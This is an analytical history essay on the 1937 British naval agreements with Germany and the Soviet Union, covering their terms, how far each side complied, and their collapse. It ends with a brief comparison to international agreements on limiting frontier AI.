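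The Admiralty also had good reason to avoid a limit on numbers. On 3 March 1936, three weeks before the treaty was signed, the government published a programme that included seven new battleships to be started between 1937 and 1939, four aircraft carriers and twenty cruisers. The annual construction budget would rise from £11 million to more than £36 million by 1939. Seven battleships of maximum size would total 245,000 tons, nearly half the old British quota. The Admiralty wanted seventy cruisers, and a ban on new heavy cruisers would help keep each ship affordable.

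Hall is much more critical, and thinks Britain almost certainly entered its agreements with Germany in "too trusting and naive a spirit". In his account, officials accepted the German ratio within days because they saw no alternative, and got nothing concrete in return. They turned to separate agreements in 1936 because they feared being bound by a treaty that neither Germany nor Japan had accepted.

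Maiolo and Hall partly answer different questions, since a sensible plan can still produce poor results. On the Admiralty's motives, Maiolo has the better case. When Chatfield recommended the 1935 ratio, he also asked for faster battleship replacement, which a navy that simply trusted Hitler would not have done. British officers also had direct evidence of German deception. In September 1935, after Germany claimed to have built a submarine in two months, the British naval attaché in Berlin wrote that he no longer believed anything the German naval command told him. The Admiralty still went on to seek an agreement that relied on Germany to report its own ships.

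## What did Germany and the Soviet Union accept in July 1937?

Britain offered Germany and the Soviet Union separate agreements in the spring of 1936 and signed both on 17 July 1937, after more than a year of negotiation. Each country accepted the usual battleship limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and promised to give Britain advance notice of its building plans. Each also obtained exceptions, and the Soviet Union's were larger.

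### What Moscow asked for

In May 1936 Karl Radek, a well-known Soviet journalist, set out his country's terms in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. The Auckland Star's *Soviet Navy* (1936), a cable from Moscow, reports two conditions: Japan had to be willing to sign a similar treaty with Britain, and no agreement could cover the Soviet fleet in the Far East. Radek argued that the Soviet Union could not limit that fleet, or even supply information about it, until it reached a naval agreement with Japan.

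Radek argued that the Soviet navy had to grow because Russia had lost nearly all its ships in the world war and hostile states were now enlarging their navies. He exaggerated the losses, since three usable dreadnoughts had survived. By hostile states he evidently meant Germany and Japan. Japan's army had held Manchuria, on the Soviet border, since 1931.

Moscow eventually signed without Japan, so it must have dropped the first condition. It kept the second. The two were connected, because the Soviet government would have had much less reason to exempt its own ships if it had known that Japan's were limited. The Evening Star's *Naval Agreements* (1937), which relays a report by the *New York Times*'s London correspondent, describes the exemption as one of the greatest difficulties in negotiating both agreements.

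### Why Germany waited for the Soviet Union

Germany would sign only if the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement, so Britain negotiated with both countries at the same time. The British government's news service reported Germany's condition in a bulletin that appears in both the Manawatu Standard's *Naval Agreements* (1937) and the Timaru Herald's *Bilateral Naval Treaties* (1937).

The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 may explain the condition, though the bulletin gives no reason for it. Germany had promised to stay within 35 per cent of British tonnage whatever other countries built, so it could not enlarge its fleet in reply to bigger Soviet ships. Its share of capital ships, 183,750 tons based on the old British quota, was enough for five ships of 35,000 tons but only three of 50,000.

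Even without a Soviet agreement, an escalator clause would have given Germany some protection by letting it exceed the ceiling once the Soviet Union did. But Germany would have been telling Britain its plans months in advance while the Soviet Union disclosed nothing. Germany also had little to lose by setting the condition, because if the talks with Moscow had failed, it would have had no limits on ship types and could have blamed the Soviets.

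Moscow gained the most from this arrangement. Britain had decided not to ratify the London Treaty until Germany accepted its terms, and Germany was waiting for the Soviet Union, so a Soviet refusal could have held up all three texts. This probably helps explain why Britain conceded so much on the Far East and cruisers.

Article 30 of the German agreement, as published in the League of Nations' *Treaty Series* (1938), allowed the agreement to take effect only once the London Treaty was in force, and only at the same time as the Soviet agreement.

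### From signature to entry into force

Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, and Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, signed both agreements for Britain. The ambassadors in London, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Ivan Maisky, signed for Germany and the Soviet Union. Another cable, *Naval Treaties*, notes that as recently as 8 July the press had reported that the talks were continuing.

Eden told the House of Commons about the agreements on 19 July. A member named Henderson asked whether British ratification depended in any way on Japan. Hansard (1937) records that Eden called this "another question" and asked him to wait for the next day's statement.

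The government's news service expected both agreements and the London Treaty to be in force by 31 July. The London Treaty was in force by then, but the agreements took effect only on 4 November, when Britain exchanged ratifications with Germany and the Soviet Union, according to the Press' report from Rugby, *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937).

The German agreement exempted ships laid down before it took effect, so the delay gave Germany another three and a half months to start ships that the new limits would have ruled out.

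A protocol to the German agreement required Britain and Germany to exchange brief details of any ship they had started, bought or finished since 1 January 1937, but this requirement expired on 1 July, sixteen days before the signing. The drafters had probably copied the clause from an earlier text. The Russian version of the Soviet agreement was late. Britain and the Soviet Union exchanged notes about it on 12 and 19 November, after the agreement had come into force.

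### How the agreements differed from the London Treaty

| Subject | London Treaty, 1936 | Agreement with Germany, 1937 | Agreement with the Soviet Union, 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest battleship | 35,000 tons; 14-inch guns, or 16-inch if a Washington power refused 14 | 35,000 tons; 16-inch guns | As for Germany, except in the Far East |
| Largest aircraft carrier and submarine | 23,000 tons and 2,000 tons | The same | The same, except in the Far East |
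| New heavy cruisers before 1943 | None, unless other countries' cruisers threatened a party's security | None in principle, but either side could start one after telling the other | Seven of 8,000 tons with 7.1-inch guns |
| Advance notification | Yearly programme and four months' notice of each ship, to every party | The same, between Germany and Britain only | The same, between the Soviet Union and Britain only, except for ships built and employed in the Far East |
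| Response to an outsider's oversized ship | Three months' consultation, then as much as security required | The same | The same, but the Far East fleet could skip the consultation |
| Limit on the whole fleet | None | 35 per cent of British tonnage, from 1935 | None |
| Expiry | End of 1942 | End of 1942 | End of 1942 |

Because Japan had refused the 14-inch gun, both agreements set the limit at 16 inches outright.

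Article 2 of each agreement barred yards in Germany and the Soviet Union from building ships above the limits, even for a foreign customer. Without this rule, a foreign navy could have ordered an oversized ship from Germany once Hitler had rejected the military limits of Versailles. Article 22 of the German agreement also banned giving or selling warships to foreign navies, as the Washington Treaty had done for its members.

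Notice followed the London pattern, with an added rule for dating its receipt. Britain was treated as receiving information on the day its representative in Berlin received it, and Germany on the day its representative in London did. Article 1 defined a month as thirty days, so the four-month wait lasted 120 days, and a government could work out exactly when it would end.

Germany had to give Britain fifteen details of each ship. These included the type of fuel and whether the ship could lay mines, but not how far it could sail without refuelling. Range mattered a great deal to Britain, which depended on merchant shipping and had to plan against raiders such as the pocket battleships. Britain could only estimate it from the ship's size and machinery.

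### Adjusting the German ratio

Britain and Germany also signed a declaration that settled some questions left over from 1935, such as what to do if Germany's share of a type of ship did not divide evenly into ships of the maximum size.

Britain had fifteen capital ships in 1937, totalling about 475,000 tons. Germany's 35 per cent share was 166,250 tons, enough for four ships of 35,000 tons with 26,250 tons left over. A fifth would have put Germany 8,750 tons above its share. The declaration let Germany round up to a whole ship, after notice and discussion, if the whole German fleet exceeded its ratio by no more than 17,500 tons, half the tonnage of a battleship, and for no more than ten years. On these figures Germany could have had the fifth ship, but the actual calculation was more complicated because its existing armoured ships also counted.

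In return, Germany agreed in principle to keep about the same proportion of old cruisers and destroyers as the British Commonwealth did. The 1935 agreement had allowed Germany to fill its entire share with new ships, while the British total included many old ones. Germany could depart from the British proportion in special circumstances, such as heavier naval building by other European powers, and needed only to tell Britain first. The declaration did not change the separate rules for submarines.

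### The Far East reservation, clause by clause

Article 2 of the Soviet agreement begins with the general rule that neither government would build or buy a ship above the limits. The article's other four paragraphs set out the Far East reservation.

The second paragraph exempts Soviet naval forces in the Far East from the limits as long as the Soviet Union and Japan have no special agreement on the subject. But the Soviet government promises not to exceed the limits there unless Japan "or any other Power in the Far East" does so first.

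The paragraph does not define such a power. China had no large warships, but Britain, France and the United States all had territory and ships in the region. A large enough American battleship for the Pacific might therefore have released the Soviet fleet from the limits as well, although the drafters were clearly thinking of Japan.

The third paragraph required Moscow, before responding, to tell London that it had decided to exceed the limits. It could not lay the ship down until London received this notice. The Evening Star reprinted most of the reservation but left out the next sentence, which exempts the Soviet government from the procedure in Article 25, the escalator clause. Without that sentence, a reader would assume that Moscow had to consult Britain for three months like everyone else.

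Under the fourth paragraph, Britain had to keep the notice confidential but could pass it in confidence to any power with which it had a similar treaty.

Under the fifth paragraph, the Soviet Union could build the oversized ships anywhere but could use them only in the Far East. It could not transfer them to the Baltic or Black Sea fleets. The paragraph does not name the Arctic, but the ban on service outside the Far East covers it. This clause mattered most to Germany, which faced the Soviet fleet in the Baltic.

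However, the ban applied only to ships that the Soviet Union built or acquired under the reservation. If the Soviet Pacific fleet had received a 45,000-ton battleship, the article would not have stopped the fleet from sending an ordinary 35,000-ton one to the Baltic in exchange.

The separate exemption from giving information covered warships built and employed in the Far East, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Treaties* (1937). In peacetime, this exemption may have mattered more to Moscow than the freedom to exceed the limits, since it applied at once and did not depend on Japan's actions.

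### If Japan built an oversized battleship

The reservation overlapped with the escalator clause, but the two differed in speed and in what the Soviet Union could do with its ship afterwards.

| | Far East reservation | Escalator clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to exceed the limits first | Japan or another power in the Far East | Any country outside the agreement |
| What Moscow had to tell London | That it had decided to exceed the limits | How, by how much and why |
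| Earliest start | When the notice reached London | Three months after the notice, following consultation |
| Where the ship could serve | The Far East only | No restriction |

Suppose Japan lays down a 45,000-ton battleship in January 1938, and on 1 March the Soviet Union decides to build one of the same size. Under the reservation, the Soviet Union sends Britain a note and can lay the keel as soon as the note arrives, without having to justify the size of its ship by the size of Japan's. Under the escalator clause, it has to explain its plans and wait ninety days, until 30 May, while Britain tries to persuade it to build something smaller.

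The choice of shipyard would have complicated this. The Soviet yards with experience of battleships were at Leningrad on the Baltic and Nikolayev near the Black Sea, and no yard in the Far East had built anything close to that size. If only ships built in the Far East were exempt from the exchange of information, Moscow might have had to send Britain the usual details of a ship built at Leningrad and wait the usual four months. The ship would also have spent years in the Baltic before it was ready to leave, and Germany could hardly have ignored it.

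Because the Soviet Union was not a party to the Anglo-German agreement, an oversized Soviet ship would in turn have entitled Germany to use its escalator clause, even if the ship was meant for Vladivostok. The Japanese ship would already have given Germany the same legal right, but a large Soviet ship under construction in Leningrad would have been a much better political excuse for using it.

The ban on transfers would also have expired too soon to do much good. Even an experienced yard needed about four years to build a battleship, and the Soviet Union had not completed one since the revolution. A ship begun in March 1938 would probably have been unfinished when the agreement ended on 31 December 1942, and the Soviet Union would then have been free to move it out of the Pacific.

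Japan laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, the day the agreements came into force, and kept her size secret. The reservation did not set a standard of proof, so Moscow could perhaps have acted on suspicion, but it had no Japanese announcement to cite.

### Seven Soviet cruisers and two German ones

The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its plan for seven 8,000-ton cruisers with 7.1-inch guns. Their displacement was within the London Treaty's limit for light cruisers, but their guns were an inch too large, which made them heavy cruisers.

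A 7.1-inch gun would fire a shell more than 50 percent heavier than a 6.1-inch gun would, because a shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its diameter.

Britain accepted the seven ships. The Timaru Herald attributed this to Japan's development of its own cruisers, but its report a day later, from the government news service, said the reason was that the Soviet Union was rebuilding a fleet that had deteriorated since the war. The second explanation fits the ships better, because the Soviet Union had laid down four of them by July 1937, two at Leningrad and two at Nikolayev, and the agreement did not confine them to the Far East.

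This upset an understanding with Germany. In June 1935 Germany had promised to build only three heavy cruisers, provided that no other power laid down any more. Eden revealed this promise in a letter to Ribbentrop on the day of the signing. Germany was entitled to five, because it was allowed 35 per cent of Britain's strength in heavy cruisers. The London Treaty of 1930 had allowed the Commonwealth 146,800 tons of them, and 35 per cent of that was 51,380 tons, or five ships of 10,000 tons.

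The Evening Star misprints the letter's date as 17 July 1936. The League of Nations text gives 17 July 1937, and the letter refers to the agreement signed that day.

Britain told Germany about the seven Soviet cruisers, and Germany replied that it could no longer keep its promise. Britain accepted this, and it had little choice, because the condition had been clear. The Soviet Union had laid down its first two cruisers in October 1935, four months after Germany made the promise.

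In his letter, Eden recognised Germany's right to start its fourth and fifth heavy cruisers "at any time", or to obtain them by converting light cruisers. The Evening Star left out this sentence and described the letter as authorising the ships under certain conditions, which makes British control sound stronger than it was. Germany said only that it was prepared not to use its right unless special circumstances compelled it to. Germany would decide which circumstances were special, and its only firm duty was to notify Britain before work began.

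Conversion was a practical possibility. Germany had laid down one large cruiser, the *Seydlitz*, in December 1936 and would lay down another, the *Lützow*, in August 1937, while the agreement awaited ratification. Officially both would have 5.9-inch guns, which made them light cruisers, but they shared the basic design of the three heavy cruisers and could take 8-inch guns instead. Both were well above 8,000 tons, so Germany could not have begun them as light cruisers once the agreement was in force.

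Article 6 of the agreement was even looser than Eden's letter. Either government could build heavy cruisers after notifying the other, without giving a reason or waiting four months, although it had to send each ship's details before laying the keel. The other government then had the same right. The article set no number for Germany, but the 35 per cent ratio did, so the cap on tonnage still restricted Germany's heavy cruisers even though the limit on ship types no longer did.

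The result somewhat favoured the Soviet Union, which could build seven heavy cruisers totalling 56,000 tons. Germany regained the right to build two, totalling 20,000 tons, and said it would wait to do so. But the Soviet Union also accepted seven as its maximum outside the Far East, and it had never before agreed to limit the number of its heavy cruisers.

### Passing information through London

Germany and the Soviet Union had no naval agreement with each other, and neither had signed the London Treaty. Each exchanged information only with Britain. Some of it could then travel further, depending on what it was:

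| Information | What Britain could do with it |
|---|---|
| Germany's yearly programme and ship details | Keep them confidential until Germany published them |
| A German decision to build more heavy cruisers | Tell other powers with similar treaties, in confidence |
| A Soviet decision to exceed the limits in the Far East | Tell other powers with similar treaties, in confidence |

If Germany had decided to start its fourth heavy cruiser, for example, it would have told Britain. The text allowed Britain to pass this on to Moscow but did not require it to. Presumably Britain could also have told France and the United States, since the London Treaty contained much the same terms.

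The two agreements gave Britain a considerable advantage, because it would receive both countries' programmes while Germany and the Soviet Union would each see only the British one. If Germany doubted a Soviet declaration, neither agreement gave it the right to ask the Soviet Union about it, and it would have to rely on whatever Britain chose to pass on.

Passing on information could also weaken a limit. In the case of the cruisers, Germany withdrew its promise because Britain told it what the Soviet Union was planning. The news was supposed to reassure Germany, but it gave Germany grounds for building more. Britain could hardly have kept quiet, since Germany would have learned of the ships eventually and might then have accused it of deception.

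The arrangement was easy to extend because each new country needed to reach agreement only with Britain, however badly it got on with the others. The Manawatu Standard reported that Britain had already begun talks with Poland, Turkey and the Scandinavian countries. Britain counted Finland as Scandinavian, so with Germany and the Soviet Union there were eight countries. Eight agreements with Britain could cover them all, whereas a separate agreement between each pair would have meant twenty-eight.

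## Were the 1937 agreements kept, and what did they restrain?

Germany and the Soviet Union both began battleships well above the sizes they had agreed to or declared. They complied better with the limits on numbers. Germany's completed fleet was still far below 35 per cent of British tonnage when Hitler dropped that limit in April 1939, and the Soviet Union started fewer than the seven heavy cruisers that Britain had accepted.

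### What Germany declared and what it built

Germany laid down the *Bismarck* in July 1936 and her sister ship, the *Tirpitz*, about four months later. Germany told Britain that each would displace 35,000 tons, but the *Bismarck* displaced about 41,000 tons and the *Tirpitz* about 42,000.

Neither ship clearly broke the size limit in the 1937 agreement, which exempted ships begun before it took effect that November. The notes of 1935 had set no maximum for a single battleship either. But they did limit Germany's total tonnage, so a false figure for one ship made room for others:

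| German capital ships, built or building | Declared (tons) | Real, approximately (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Three armoured ships ("pocket battleships") | 30,000 | 34,000 |
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 52,000 | 64,000 |
| *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 70,000 | 83,000 |
| Total | 152,000 | 181,000 |

Germany's allowance in 1937, set as a share of British capital-ship tonnage, was 166,250 tons. The declared tonnage of its seven ships was 14,250 tons below that, but their real tonnage was about 15,000 tons above it. The excess may never have become an actual breach, because Britain was building five new battleships, which would raise the German allowance as they entered service.

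The false figures made more difference to heavy cruisers. Germany declared 10,000 tons for each ship, but the real figure was about 14,000. Its share of tonnage allowed five ships at the declared size but only three at the real size.

In 1937 Germany said it would hold back its fourth and fifth heavy cruisers unless special circumstances arose. According to *Naval Agreements*, the *Evening Star* report of the terms, its stated reason was an "earnest desire" to save the ban on new heavy cruisers. In December 1938, citing Soviet naval building, it told Britain that it would put 8-inch guns in the *Seydlitz* and the *Lützow* after all, and would also build up to equality with Britain in submarines. A British admiral, Andrew Cunningham, went to Berlin for the "friendly discussion" that the 1935 notes required before Germany exceeded 45 per cent in submarines, but the Germans did not change their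 minds.

Germany had used its options as the texts allowed, by giving notice first. It completed only three heavy cruisers; it sold the unfinished *Lützow* to the Soviet Union in 1940 and never finished the *Seydlitz*.

Britain seems to have accepted 35,000 tons as the *Bismarck*'s displacement until the war, although its attaché in Berlin had stopped trusting the German naval command in 1935. The Germans had also understated how deep the ship sat in the water. British planners reportedly took the shallow declared draught as a sign that Germany was preparing to fight in the Baltic, so the false declaration may have misled them about German strategy as well as the ship. They probably had no reliable displacement figure until they could question survivors after the *Bismarck* sank in May 1941.

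### Japan's silence

Meanwhile Britain, France and the United States were trying to find out what Japan was building. In February 1938 they asked it for an assurance that it was keeping within the limits of the London Treaty of 1936, and Japan refused. According to Papers Past's *Sky as Limit*, a press report from Washington dated 12 February, American officials saw the refusal as a direct challenge to an unlimited naval race.

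The Japanese ambassador in London then called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would be enough. The American chargé d'affaires, Herschel Johnson, reported the British answer. Japan would have to state that it had built no ships outside the limits, was building none and had no present intention of doing so. It would also have to give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warn the other powers before it changed its plans. In return, the British saw no objection to giving Japan similar information, and they did not think they would have to publish the figures. They had little hope of an agreement, and no agreement followed.

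The escalator clause (Article 25) could be invoked only if a country outside the treaty had built or authorised an oversized ship, and nobody could prove that Japan had done so. The French said they had been unable to confirm it. The U.S. State Department saw "no completely convincing evidence" and at first preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, although that article did not allow larger ships.

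The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, gave way on the article but proposed a different explanation for using it. Japan's refusal to give information, he suggested, left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports that it was building oversized ships. Under this reasoning, the powers did not need proof, and Japan could have kept them from using the article by providing the information.

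Hull's inference was correct, since Japan had laid down the *Yamato* four months earlier. But the same inference would have been just as damaging to a government that was keeping within the limits and disliked disclosing its plans.

### Should there be a new ceiling at all?

The United States gave notice on 31 March 1938 that it would exceed the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, which began the three months of consultation the treaty required. Earlier that month, Hull had said his government had no intention whatever of accepting another upper limit on the size of battleships or their guns.

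Britain badly wanted a limit on ship size. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador, reported on a meeting on 12 April at which Admiral Chatfield explained that Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union would require it to announce a definite programme to both. It could not do so until it knew how large its own ships would be. Chatfield and his colleagues argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French naval expert feared that without a limit the continental navies would start building larger ships of other types too.

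In early May the Americans offered a limit of 45,000 tons, which the U.S. State Department called the lowest figure it could accept. When the British tried for less, the department told Kennedy to offer them either 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns or no agreed limit. It added that it had agreed to any limit largely because of the British arguments.

The 1937 agreements therefore had at least one effect on a major navy. Without them, Chatfield would have had a weaker case, and the Americans might well have kept their freedom to build battleships of any size. The effect was modest, because 45,000 tons was the size the Americans had decided they needed.

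The new ceiling was also still far below the size of the *Yamato*.

### Changing five countries' limits

Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Each separate agreement then needed its own amendment. Kennedy had reported the British plan for this at the beginning of June.

| Country | How the new ceiling applied | Date |
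|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Protocol to the London Treaty | 30 June 1938 |
| Germany | Matching protocol with Britain | 30 June 1938 |
| Soviet Union | Matching protocol with Britain | 6 July 1938 |
| Poland | Britain planned to delay ratifying their new agreement until a matching protocol was ready | Not fixed in June |
| Italy | Accession to the London protocol | 2 December 1938 |

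The dates for the signatories and Italy come from UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The other dates come from UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938) and *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938). Each protocol took effect on the day it was signed, whereas the agreements had taken effect more than three months after signature.

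Two governments said they would stay below the new maximum. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons that Britain did not intend for the present to build above 40,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). He hoped the other European naval powers would do the same. The French foreign minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, had already promised that France would keep to the old limits as long as no continental European power exceeded them. Papers Past's *New Battleships*, a cable of 29 June, gives the British figure as 42,000 tons, but Duff Cooper's statement the next day is better evidence.

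He also confirmed that the change did not alter Germany's ratio. Germany could now build larger battleships, but fewer of them. On the 1937 figures, its share was enough for four ships of 35,000 tons or three of 45,000.

Germany could now have corrected its declarations for the *Bismarck* and the *Tirpitz*, because their real sizes were below the current legal limit. But it would have had to admit that the earlier figures were false, and the extra tonnage would have counted against its share.

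### The Soviet battleships

The Soviet Union laid down the *Sovetsky Soyuz* at Leningrad on 15 July 1938, nine days after signing its protocol. She was the first of a class of battleships designed to displace about 58,000 tons and carry nine 16-inch guns. The protocol allowed guns of that size, but the design was some 13,000 tons over the new ceiling. The Soviet Union began a second ship at Nikolayev in October and two more on the White Sea over the next two years.

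| Ships | Laid down | Limit on each ship at that date (tons) | Declared (tons) | Real or design figure, approximately (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 1936 | None in the 1935 notes; 35,000 in the London Treaty, which Germany had not signed | 35,000 | 41,000 and 42,000 |
| German heavy cruisers | 1935–1937 | None in the 1935 notes | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| *Sovetsky Soyuz* class | 1938–1940 | 45,000 | Uncertain | 58,000 |

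It is much less clear what the Soviet Union declared to Britain about these ships than what Germany declared about its own. The exemption for Far Eastern ships should not have applied to a ship built at Leningrad.

The Far East reservation might have excused the battleships' size, since Japan had exceeded the limits first. But it is unclear whether Moscow ever gave London the required notice. The Soviet government also wanted battleships for its western seas, so the reservation could hardly have justified the whole class.

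According to Hall, Britain and Germany accepted 16-inch guns for Soviet battleships in 1937 largely because neither believed that the Soviet Union could build them in the foreseeable future. They were right about the limits of Soviet shipyards. The Soviet Union cancelled one of the four battleships under construction in 1940 and stopped work on the others after the German invasion of June 1941, when the *Sovetsky Soyuz* was only about a fifth complete. Britain seems not to have known the real design during the war, and the figure became widely known only decades later.

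The Soviet government had also tried to buy a battleship in the United States. American naval architects drew up designs of more than 60,000 tons, but Washington would not approve anything above 45,000 because the London Treaty applied to ships that American yards built for foreign customers. The Americans ultimately built no battleship for Moscow. This rule, introduced by the Washington Treaty in 1922, was harder for an outside country to evade than promises it had made itself, because the country building the ship enforced the rule.

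The Soviet Union complied better with its cruiser limit. Hall writes that it first asked for nine or ten ships with 7.1-inch guns and settled for seven. It built only four in its western yards, three fewer than the limit allowed, and had begun all four before the signing. It built two more in the Far East, where the limit did not apply. Its next cruiser class had 6-inch guns.

### Poland, the Nordic countries and Italy

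Poland signed its agreement with Britain in the spring of 1938, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden followed later that year. These states gave up very little. Poland's largest modern warships were destroyers of about 2,000 tons. Denmark and Norway planned no ships near the limits, and Finland had finished its two coast-defence ships. Sweden was considering new coast-defence ships of less than 8,000 tons with 10-inch guns, which the London rules allowed.

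They mainly gave up secrecy, and in return they received British building plans. Poland would have found German plans more useful, but Britain had promised to keep those confidential.

Their quick agreement does not show that the method could have restrained a small navy with larger ambitions. Turkey raised serious objections and never reached an agreement.

Hall records that Italy, a much more important addition, finally joined in December 1938 as a condition of its friendship pact with Britain. By then it had started all four of its new battleships. It declared them at 35,000 tons, but they displaced more than 40,000. The first two, begun in 1934, had broken the Washington Treaty, which still bound Italy at the time, but their real size was legal under the 1938 ceiling.

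Britain already had reason to doubt Italian figures. In 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and British engineers secretly worked out that she was well above 10,000 tons. Britain did not use this to keep Italy out. It probably preferred Italy to be committed to some limits and to advance notification, even if it had to treat the declarations with caution.

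### Germany drops the ratio

On 31 March 1939, two weeks after German troops occupied Prague, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain promised to support Poland if anything clearly threatened its independence. The British Government published the text in *The British War Blue Book*. Germany answered with a memorandum dated 27 April, and Hitler announced its contents to the Reichstag the next day.

In the memorandum the German Government accused Britain of encircling Germany and claimed that this had removed the basis of the naval agreement. It treated some obligations as ended and kept others:

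| Obligation | Germany's position in April 1939 | Britain's reply in June |
|---|---|---|
| The 35 per cent ratio and the separate submarine limit (1935) | Ended | Permanent unless both governments agreed to a change |
| The declaration on applying the ratio (1937) | Ended | The same |
| Exchange of building plans (1937) | Ended, for lack of trust | In force until the end of 1942 |
| Limits on the size and guns of ships (1937) | Still in force | Welcome in principle, but not enough on their own |

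The German Government (1939) said its offer to keep the limits on ships would help avoid a general naval race, and that it was ready to negotiate. Chamberlain confirmed on 8 May that Germany had not consulted Britain first (Hansard, 1939).

The timing fits Germany's building plans at least as well as its complaint about Poland. In January Hitler had approved Plan Z, a building programme that included six battleships of about 52,000 tons each. Those six alone would have totalled about 312,000 tons, nearly twice Germany's whole share of capital ships on the British figures for 1937. The ratio had barely restricted Germany while its yards were busy with its first ships, but it would have hindered this plan.

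Germany did not keep its promise on the size limit either. On 15 July 1939 it laid down the first of the six battleships, which was about 7,000 tons over the ceiling. She was the first German battleship to which the 1937 agreement clearly applied. Work on her stopped soon after the war began.

Britain's reply is dated 23 June, but its ambassador delivered it in Berlin on 28 June, according to Papers Past's *British Denial*. A German law journal's reprint, *Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939), also gives 28 June. Britain argued that Germany could not end either agreement on its own. Germany also had not invoked the only ground for review given in the 1935 notes, an upset to the naval balance.

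The British also noticed that the German offer did not limit the number of heavy cruisers. Only the ratio had held Germany to five, so without it Germany could build more and still claim to respect the 1937 agreement. Britain asked Germany to confirm that it would keep to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns.

Britain also cancelled the forecasts of its future strength that it had been giving Germany. It asked when Germany wanted to hold talks and how Germany would ensure that neither side could abandon a new agreement without the other's consent, but the two countries were at war within ten weeks.

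### How the other agreements ended

The war ended most of the remaining restraints. On 10 September 1939 France suspended the London Treaty under its wartime clause, as the American ambassador in Paris, William Bullitt (1939), reported to Washington.

It is unclear whether Britain or the Soviet Union formally ended their agreement before it was due to expire in 1942. After the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939 and Britain went to war with Germany, Britain had good reason to stop sending its building plans to Moscow. By the time Britain and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941, the German invasion was halting work on the large Soviet ships.

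### Information and time, or cover for rearmament?

Hall considers the agreements of the later 1930s failures that had "no effect on the actual behaviour" of the states that signed them. In his view, they let governments do what they wanted and banned only what those governments would not or could not do anyway. He adds that the United States regarded the separate agreements as worthless, partly because it cared more about Japan.

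Most of the evidence supports him, especially the German and Soviet battleships. But "no effect" is a slight overstatement, because Britain's need to give Germany and the Soviet Union a definite figure helped persuade the Americans to accept a ceiling in 1938.

Hall suggests that the German agreements may have helped Britain by accident. The British knew from them how large a fleet Germany was aiming for, and did not fear a fleet of that size. Without that knowledge, he argues, Britain might have spent money on still more battleships instead of aircraft, with possibly disastrous results in 1940. This is plausible but hard to test, because the Treasury had its own reasons to limit naval spending and the government already wanted a stronger air force.

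In his account of the Royal Navy's dealings with Nazi Germany, Maiolo gives the Admiralty more credit for intending such benefits. He says it hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet, which Britain knew how to fight, and away from one built to attack merchant shipping. On this view, the hidden 6,000 tons in the *Bismarck* mattered less than Germany's use of its steel for battleships.

Germany's fleet in September 1939 partly supports this. It had two battleships, three armoured ships and 57 submarines, many of which were too small for the Atlantic. But Germany's limited shipyards and Hitler's decision to go to war years before Plan Z was due to be completed explain the fleet's small size at least as well as British diplomacy does. The 1935 agreement had also allowed Germany the submarines that later became the greatest danger to British shipping.

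The argument that the agreements gave Germany cover to rearm is strongest for 1935, when Britain accepted a much larger German navy and Germany no longer had to hide its submarines. It is weaker for 1937, when Germany was already rearming openly and had little need of another treaty to excuse it. The 1937 agreement did make Germany's false figures more credible, since a formal declaration of 35,000 tons was easier to believe than a newspaper report.

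The declarations were still of some use. Britain knew fairly accurately how many large ships Germany was building and what guns they would carry, which are harder to hide than a few thousand tons of extra displacement. It might have learned much of this from attachés and agents anyway.

Historians have paid less attention to the Soviet agreement, though Neilson (2008), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-Soviet Naval Agreement of 1937*, studies it in its own right. The agreement was probably useful to Britain mainly because Germany would not sign without it. It barely restrained the Soviet navy, because the cruiser limit was higher than Moscow needed and the battleship limit lasted less than two weeks after the two governments raised it.

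Hall's broader criticism, that the whole naval system was not comprehensive, applies most clearly to 1938. Japan was outside the system and disclosed nothing, and within five months the maximum size of a battleship had risen for every major navy inside it as a result. The separate agreements had brought in Germany and the Soviet Union, but they could not make up for the absence of Japan, whose ships the others most wanted to know about.

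## What do these cases suggest for bringing outsiders into AI rules?

AI rules now raise much the same problem as the League of Nations' naval scheme of 1924. A few companies or governments accept limits, and someone has to persuade the others to follow limits they had no part in setting.

### Who compares AI with battleships?

Most writers on AI agreements look for precedents in later arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes studies that draw on Cold War missile treaties and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing nuclear examples: the dangers are comparable, hostile superpowers left a long record of verifiable agreements, and people who work on AI already know the ideas.

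A smaller group uses the Washington Treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats it as a precedent for a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model, because the treaty put numerical limits on ships not yet built. He imagines an agreement among NATO members and China that leaves out some states with much weaker AI industries. He would let a signatory withdraw at four months' notice because one of those outsiders might catch up. If none could, he would drop the withdrawal clause, partly because of the Washington Treaty's "relative success".

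That is an odd lesson, since the Washington Treaty had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it. Finke also dates Japan's notice to the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it in December 1934, less than thirteen years after signing.

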